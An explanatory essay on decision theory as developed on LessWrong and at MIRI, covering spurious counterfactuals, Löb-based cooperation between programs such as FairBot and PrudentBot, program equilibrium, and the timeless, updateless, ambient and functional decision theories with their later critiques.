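The third step is true because, in formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. X outputs a, so any statement that begins "if I output b" is true. LaVictoire calls such a statement a spurious counterfactual. The sequence is consistent, since X proves that it will output a and then does so.

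Forbidding X to prove statements about its own output doesn't solve the problem, because such statements can occur in coded form and no program can recognize every coding of itself. X also isn't guaranteed to find the sensible proofs first, even if they are shorter. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, showed that a valid but badly designed proof search can reach the spurious proof first, and gRR showed that malicious code in the game can fool an agent whose proof search is sound.

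The trap relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Suppose the game contains code that searches all proofs for a particular spurious counterfactual and shows it to X. If the counterfactual is provable, the code will find it, X will act on it, and X's action will make it true. The system can prove this chain of reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the counterfactual, and X makes the wrong choice.

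### From constant strategies to Löb's theorem

Part III, *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, avoids the trap by having X work out how its opponent Y would respond to simpler programs, rather than what would happen if X itself did something. X then imitates the program that does best. LaVictoire meant this as an implementation of timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky claimed in *Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT achieves mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

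The earliest design compares only constant strategies. In Newcomb's Problem, X works out that the predictor fills the box for a program that always one-boxes and leaves it empty for one that always two-boxes, so X one-boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X defects against a program that always cooperates, since it can take 70, and against one that always defects. When X plays a copy of itself, it therefore calculates that the copy would defect against either constant strategy. Cooperating appears to be worth 10 and defecting 30, so both copies defect.

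X also has a problem with weak predictors. If the predictor can work out what the constant strategies do but not what X does, X takes one box and finds it empty. LaVictoire therefore added what he calls a sanity check. Before X imitates the best strategy, it tries to prove that Y will respond to X as Y responds to that strategy. This prevents exploitation, but two copies of X still defect against each other.

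To get cooperation, LaVictoire lets X imitate programs that predict Y's move and respond to it by a fixed rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the predicted move, or do the opposite. X finds the rule that does best against Y, applies the sanity check, and makes the move the rule gives. LaVictoire compares each rule to a deal X could offer Y, such as "I'll cooperate if I can deduce that you will". X picks the best deal Y would accept, and neither side has to send a message.

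Against a copy of X, the matching rule does best, because the copy cooperates with it and no rule gets more than 50. Each copy then tries to prove that the other will cooperate. Neither can run the other's code, since that would start an endless chain of simulations, but Löb's theorem makes this unnecessary. If there were a proof that one copy's check succeeds, that copy would cooperate, so the other's check would succeed and it would cooperate too. Since a proof that the checks succeed would make them succeed, LaVictoire concluded that the proof exists and both copies cooperate.

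The design has limits even if this argument works. Each program insists on its favourite deal, so two programs with different favourites may reach no deal, although each would have accepted a compromise. A reader commenting on *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory* objected that X is given the world already divided into itself, other agents and "dumb matter", when finding those divisions is part of the problem.

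### The flaw and its repair

The post now opens with a warning that its main result is flawed as written, and that LaVictoire first thought the flaw was fatal but later found a fix. The flaw arose in comparing the rules. X sometimes had to wait for another program's search to fail before it knew what that program would do. A consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that its own search for some statement will fail. The other program therefore couldn't deduce what X would do, which broke the circular reasoning that Löb's theorem needs.

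Later in 2012, orthonormal published a repaired program, Masquerade, which imitates only two simple programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It searches for proofs first in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and then in a series of stronger systems. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A stronger system can prove that the search in a weaker one won't find a false proof. Masquerade defects against programs that always cooperate or always defect, and cooperates with itself.

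Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, then found a gap in the new proof. LaVictoire called it "a real problem," but Benja Fallenstein later supplied the missing argument.

Part III promised a Part IV about bargaining and a problem where TDT "falls short of common sense", but Part IV seems never to have appeared. In June 2013, LaVictoire announced the preprint *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* in a post of the same name, which listed the sequence only as far as Part 3.75, the repair. The list also omits the versions of ambient and updateless decision theory that Part I promised.

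### FairBot and PrudentBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) stated the problem more cleanly. It began as a preprint from a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and its six co-authors include LaVictoire and Yudkowsky. It starts from a result from the 1980s, that a program can cooperate if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. The paper calls this program CliqueBot, and it is close to a working version of Z. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots that differ in a trivial detail of their code will defect against each other.

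FairBot, which Slepnev introduced in 2010, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but they always cooperate. Let A be the statement that one FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the other does:

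1. By FairBot's definition, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. PA can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

No similar argument leads to defection, because a FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails, and PA can't prove that the search will fail. The FairBots don't have to recognize each other or share code, and they can even use different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

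FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 50 when it could have had 70. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a condition: it cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot can't be exploited, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. The added condition needs the stronger system, PA+1, because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

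With the primer's payoffs, the results for the program in each row are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CliqueBot | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| FairBot | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| PrudentBot | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

"Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer" defends taking 70 from a harmless opponent, which may look mean, by arguing that almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot. For example, a cold virus could be said to "choose" not to mutate into something worse, but nobody repays it by infecting their friends.

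PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against every opponent in the table, but this doesn't make it optimal in general. An opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of a program. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Other opponents are too slow or complicated for a program with fixed proving power. It was an open question whether "optimal" could be usefully defined despite these difficulties. Bargaining, the planned subject of Part IV, was also an open question.

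The results are also weaker evidence against CDT than they may seem. One of the primer's commenters had argued that the real game is to choose a strategy that others will read, and that CDT handles this game perfectly well. A programmer who submits PrudentBot causes the opponent's program to read its code and respond to it, so a programmer who follows CDT has a causal reason to submit it. Economists treat the exchange of programs in this way. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither programmer gains by submitting a different one, and two CliqueBots are an example. The disagreement with CDT remains only for an agent whose partner reasons as it does but cannot respond to anything the agent causes. FairBot and PrudentBot don't settle that case, since neither calculates expected utility, and LaVictoire still hoped for an actual implementation of TDT or updateless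 decision theory in this setting.

Barasz and colleagues concede much of what ksvanhorn had said about practical use. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their programs depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps on impossibly long computations. They regard human mind-reading as only a very faint analogy and don't think the theorems apply straightforwardly to governments or companies either.

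### Programs with limited resources

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. In 2016 the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. It implies that two FairBots that check every proof up to some length will cooperate if the limit is high enough. The limit makes the programs computable, but they are still slow because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

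Simulation takes less computation if the endless chain can be made to stop. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) does this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that move, so both cooperate. With ε at 5%, the average chain length is 20. The program can be exploited slightly, since it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time and gets an average payoff of 29 instead of 30.

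Oesterheld's method doesn't extend well to three or more players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). They proved that if the programs can all see the same random numbers, simulation can support essentially the same range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's comparison of source code, without depending on identical code. They also proved that simulation can't support the full range without shared random numbers.

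## Timeless, updateless and ambient decision theory

FairBot and PrudentBot do well in one kind of game, but neither is a general rule for choosing. In *Decision Theories*, LaVictoire sets five conditions for a rule that would improve on CDT:

1. People can formalize it at least as well as CDT.
2. Its answers are at least as good as CDT's. It gets one-player games right, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it matches or beats a Nash equilibrium if the other player is willing and able to do the same.
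3. It outperforms CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reaches mutual cooperation with some agents where CDT reaches mutual defection, it doesn't cooperate when its partner defects, and "arguably" it defects against a partner who would cooperate regardless.
4. It one-boxes in Newcomb's Problem.
5. It is reasonably simple, without a collection of ad hoc rules.

The fifth condition rules out following CDT with a special exception for Omega. Timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) and ambient decision theory (ADT) seemed to LaVictoire to meet all five conditions, though he admitted that his sketches of them were massively oversimplified.

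### What the three theories share

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, wrote in the comments that the three theories share a view of what a decision is that differs from that of CDT and EDT. In all three, you decide a "logical fact", namely what your program outputs, and the consequences of your decision are whatever follows logically from that fact. If X's program outputs "one-box", an accurate prediction of that program is also "one-box", so the opaque box is full.

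Vladimir Nesov thought the word "logical" added little, because an agent could treat its decision as a physical event and work out what that event implies about near-copies elsewhere. Dai replied that a program's output is easy to specify, whereas to specify the physical event, an agent might need to know the laws of physics and its own position in spacetime. He added that the agent would still be deducing logical consequences.

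### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarized his theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), after Dai complained that people had wasted time guessing what it was. A TDT agent chooses as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever that computation runs.

Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are about to multiply 123 by 456, and you know the exact physical state of each but haven't done the multiplication. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. The standard rules for causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, don't allow this inference, because you already knew both physical states. You were uncertain only about the arithmetic, so Yudkowsky adds a node to the graph for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays.

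A TDT agent adds a similar node to the graph for its own decision. CDT uses the probability of an outcome if an act were performed, while TDT uses the outcome's probability if "this computation" had a certain output. In Newcomb's Problem, arrows lead from the node to both X's act and Omega's prediction, so X gets $1,000,000 by setting the node to "one-box" and $1,000 by setting it to "two-box". In the Smoking Lesion, no arrow leads from the node to the lesion, so cancer is equally likely either way and the agent smokes.

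In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's Problem differs from cases like the Smoking Lesion. Yudkowsky answers that the two differ even by CDT's standards. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before Omega makes its prediction, but it would never commit to giving up smoking, because the commitment would have no effect on the lesion. This doesn't show that an agent that made no such commitment should one-box, which is the claim two-boxers deny.

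TDT also needs someone to supply the graph. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not fully explain how to draw one for computations that are only loosely correlated, or that reason about each other without exact simulation. But he argued that CDT is worse off, since it takes its "if" statements as given, like "mana from heaven". That is a fair defence under LaVictoire's first condition, which only requires a theory to be as formal as CDT.

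The third condition is harder to meet. In a comment on *Ingredients*, Dai described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which you submit a program to play for you. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The other programs run TDT, and each has an even chance of meeting another TDT program or yours. If yours runs CDT, it defects, so a TDT program's expected score from cooperating is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. Its expected score from defecting is only 1, since the other TDT programs would defect too. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submitted a TDT program instead, everyone would cooperate and yours would get 5.

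Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems where the payoff depends on what you decide, not on the algorithm you use to decide. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting them. But he didn't know which side "acts first" in such a standoff.

### Updateless and ambient decision theory

Dai presented UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which he wrote because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision program of an AI. The program has its own source code and an input containing all its memories and observations, and it must choose an output. Any other program that runs the same code, or an equivalent version of it, on the same input will get the same output.

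Dai treats the physical universe as a program with the agent's code inside it. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates, with a probability for each and a utility for each way a candidate might run. The agent estimates how the candidates would run for each output it could give, then chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai's theory is called "updateless" because its agent keeps every possibility at its original weight, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent discards those that its observations rule out. Dai's agent can still learn from experience. In one of his examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. After one red ball, the best probability for another is 4/9. A Bayesian agent gets this by updating, while Dai's agent gets it because its response to the input "one red ball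 so far" affects its score only in sequences that begin with red.

In the original version of UDT, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which is a response to every possible input. LaVictoire's description of UDT as a search for the best policy "for all possible versions of you" fits this later version.

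Dai left two large problems unsolved. Nobody knew how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't proved, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition" module that does this somehow. He also didn't know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

ADT replaces the module with proof. Dai explains in his comment on the primer that an ADT agent considers only the consequences it can deduce. For example, it might prove that it gets $1,000,000 if its program outputs "one-box" and $1,000 if it outputs "two-box", and then output "one-box".

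An agent that has already proved it won't take an option can derive spurious counterfactuals about that option. LaVictoire writes that ADT uses "a kind of diagonalization" to keep the final decision from distorting the predictions. For example, a programmer could add the rule that if the agent proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. A sound proof system can then never prove in advance that the agent will reject an option. This makes ADT more definite than UDT, but an agent may have no useful proof about a predictor it only partly understands.

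### Three cases that separate the theories

A reader of the primer asked which problems have different answers under TDT, UDT and ADT. The body of the post does not include any such problems.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert with no money. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him once you arrive. Elias Schmied sets the price at $1,000 in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). Once you are in the city, paying can't cause your rescue, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT agrees, because you already know that you are safe and paying would give you no further good news. The driver foresees this and leaves followers of both theories in the desert. A UDT agent pays, because it compares policies and would rather lose $1,000 than die. Yudkowsky also lists the case among those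 that TDT solves, since the driver's prediction depends on the output of the agent's computation.

The second case is Newcomb's Problem with both boxes transparent. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that X would take only that box if X saw it was full. LaVictoire wrote in a comment that a CDT agent will always find the large box empty, while a UDT or ADT agent will always find it full and take only that box. He said TDT "might two-box in that case, actually".

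This is puzzling if TDT pays the driver, because the cases have the same structure. In both, the agent chooses after seeing the result of the prediction. A TDT agent that holds the full box fixed will take both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more. It will take one box if it reasons that the box would have been empty had its computation output "two-box". It pays the driver only if it reasons in this second way.

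The counterfactual mugging shows the difference between TDT and UDT more clearly. Omega tosses a fair coin. If you lose, it asks you for $100. If you win, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. You have lost the toss and must decide whether to pay.

Dai works through this case with an agent that starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $0 after losing and $10,100 after winning, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 more in advance, so a UDT agent pays. Even if Omega is imperfect, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of the favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

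TDT's extra node doesn't help here. The agent's computation affects Omega's prediction but not the coin, so an agent that has updated on losing the toss sees only the $100 it would pay. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation with philosophers that he posted, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives this failure as the reason later theories superseded TDT.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes, large box full | Counterfactual mugging, toss lost |
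|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuse | two-box | refuse |
| EDT | refuse | two-box | refuse |
| TDT | pay | depends on the version | refuse |
| UDT | pay | one-box | pay |

It is debatable whether UDT's last answer is a strength. The policy is worth $4,950 before the toss, but if there is only one toss, someone who has lost it will never receive any of that money. In the 2021 exchange, the MIRI researcher Abram Demski said that updatelessness was still being debated. He asked which starting probabilities the agent should use, how much information it should ignore, and whether realistic agents even have such a starting point.

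### Three reasons for caring

LaVictoire's first reason is that some people regarded these theories as a natural foundation for AI, partly because CDT seems to recommend abandoning CDT. Changing your own code is an action with causal effects, so a CDT agent that expects to meet Omega next week has a causal reason to rewrite itself today as a one-boxer.

He mentions "some weird caveats". A CDT agent that rewrites itself will afterwards care only about other agents' decisions that come after the change. Suppose Omega scanned the agent yesterday and could foresee both the rewrite and how the new program would behave. A true TDT agent would one-box, since the prediction still tracks its output, but the CDT agent's descendant would two-box, because nothing it did today could have caused yesterday's prediction. Yudkowsky called this descendant a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

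A commenter pointed out that causal influence matters here, not time as such. The new agent isn't concerned with decisions that the rewriting can't affect, even if they are in the future. LaVictoire agreed, but when the commenter asked whether he understood the effect well enough to call this obviously correct, he said "we don't really understand it yet".

Self-modification thus gives CDT agents a reason to leave CDT, but not to adopt UDT in full. Dai argued that TDT has the same problem, because a TDT agent playing in person in his game with the submitted programs would rewrite itself to defect if the stakes were high enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) still treats stability as a test of rationality, calling a theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent". By that test, Dai's game counts against TDT as much as Newcomb's Problem counts against CDT.

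In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger gives a less direct motive for MIRI's work than the one LaVictoire reports. He says MIRI studied decision theory because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are a cluster of confusing issues that reveal gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning, not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". On this account, the puzzles could be worth studying even if nobody built an AI that ran UDT.

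The second reason concerns rationality's reputation, because people cite CDT's results as evidence that rational agents can't cooperate, or that it is better not to be rational. LaVictoire answers that rationality need not mean CDT, so a better theory would repair that reputation even if nobody could apply it to real problems. Many philosophers don't find CDT's results embarrassing. Schwarz describes it as standard lore that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. For instance, nobody would blackmail someone known to be willing to expose a blackmailer even if it hurt him badly. This reason therefore has force only for readers who already think that CDT's losses count against it.

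The third and most ambitious reason is that the new theories might help explain morality. LaVictoire suspects that morality has no basis outside human brains, and asks why people nevertheless distinguish what they want from what is right. He suggests that if you feed people's wants into one of the new theories, many familiar moral rules might come out as equilibrium behaviour, as cooperation does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He credits fuller versions of the idea to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* and to Hofstadter's work on superrationality.

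One commenter objected that people would still distinguish what they want from what is right even if no such pattern emerged. LaVictoire agreed, and said he would then look for another foundation for ethics, or perhaps stop taking moral intuitions at face value. His third condition already fits awkwardly with ethics, because it would arguably have an agent exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally, which most moral codes forbid.

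He called the idea speculative because nobody could work out how agents with these theories would bargain. They might settle on a fair split, or they might all threaten one another, like drivers in a game of chicken who each try to commit to going straight. He thought and hoped they would split fairly, but without a theory of bargaining there was no equilibrium from which to derive moral rules.

### Functional decision theory

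The best-known member of the family today is functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An FDT agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, as two calculators do when both add 6,288 and 1,048. Omega's model of X depends on X's decision function in this way, but a lesion does not, so an FDT agent one-boxes and smokes.

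FDT is closer to a new name for Dai's approach than to a fourth theory. Bensinger explained in the 2021 exchange that "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to cover too many proposals. Soares recalled that Dai declined to be a co-author, partly because the paper emphasized causal graphs and he preferred to work with conditional probabilities. In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, separated three questions: whether you identify with your algorithm or your physical body, whether you use causal or evidential reasoning, and whether you update. He thought FDT was mainly about the first. Bensinger said the paper was also meant to endorse updatelessness, while leaving the second question open.

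Renaming the theory didn't explain how an agent should reason about outputs its function doesn't produce. To evaluate two-boxing, an agent whose function in fact outputs "one-box" must suppose that it outputs "two-box", which is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 has some answer other than 7,336. Ordinary logic can't be used to work out what else would be different, because anything follows from a contradiction. In a puzzle, the story makes clear which predictions should change along with the output. A general theory would need a rule for this, an account of logical counterfactuals, and neither Yudkowsky's graphs nor Dai's intuition module provides one.

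### From 2023 to 2026

Dai became less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggests that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He isn't sure that UDT is "even on the right track". He lists seven problems, most of them wide open as far as he knows, including logical counterfactuals. Another is a new version of his 2009 game, in which a few CDT agents hidden in a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents do better than the rest.

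Two of the others bear on LaVictoire's reasons for caring about decision theory. Agents may race to commit themselves first so that everyone else has to adapt to them, which is the bargaining problem that made his account of morality speculative. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out how its decisions are linked to those of others. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they could follow the theory even if it is correct.

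By July 2026, Schmied thought the debate between the forum and academic philosophers had reached an impasse. He illustrates it with a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left one that will burn you to death if you take it, while the right one will cover your home in glitter that takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted you would take the right one, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb. A policy of taking the left box almost always avoids the cleaning, and committing to it in advance is better unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, calls the recommendation "insane".

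Schmied proposes that we stop calling such choices rational. Everyone agrees that committing yourself in advance can help, so he suggests making one general commitment now, to act in future as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver and takes the box with the bomb, out of loyalty to their earlier self. Schmied argues that CDT's caveat about earlier predictions hardly matters for people, since nobody has modelled them closely enough.

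This proposal gives up little that causal decision theorists were defending, since they can make the commitment and still call the later act irrational. It still needs an account of counterfactuals to determine which commitments would have been best, and Schmied treats that as a separate problem. He also prefers a different framing. The post's sequence, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, goes on to argue that the forum's full view makes sense only with substantial metaphysical assumptions, and that those assumptions are true.
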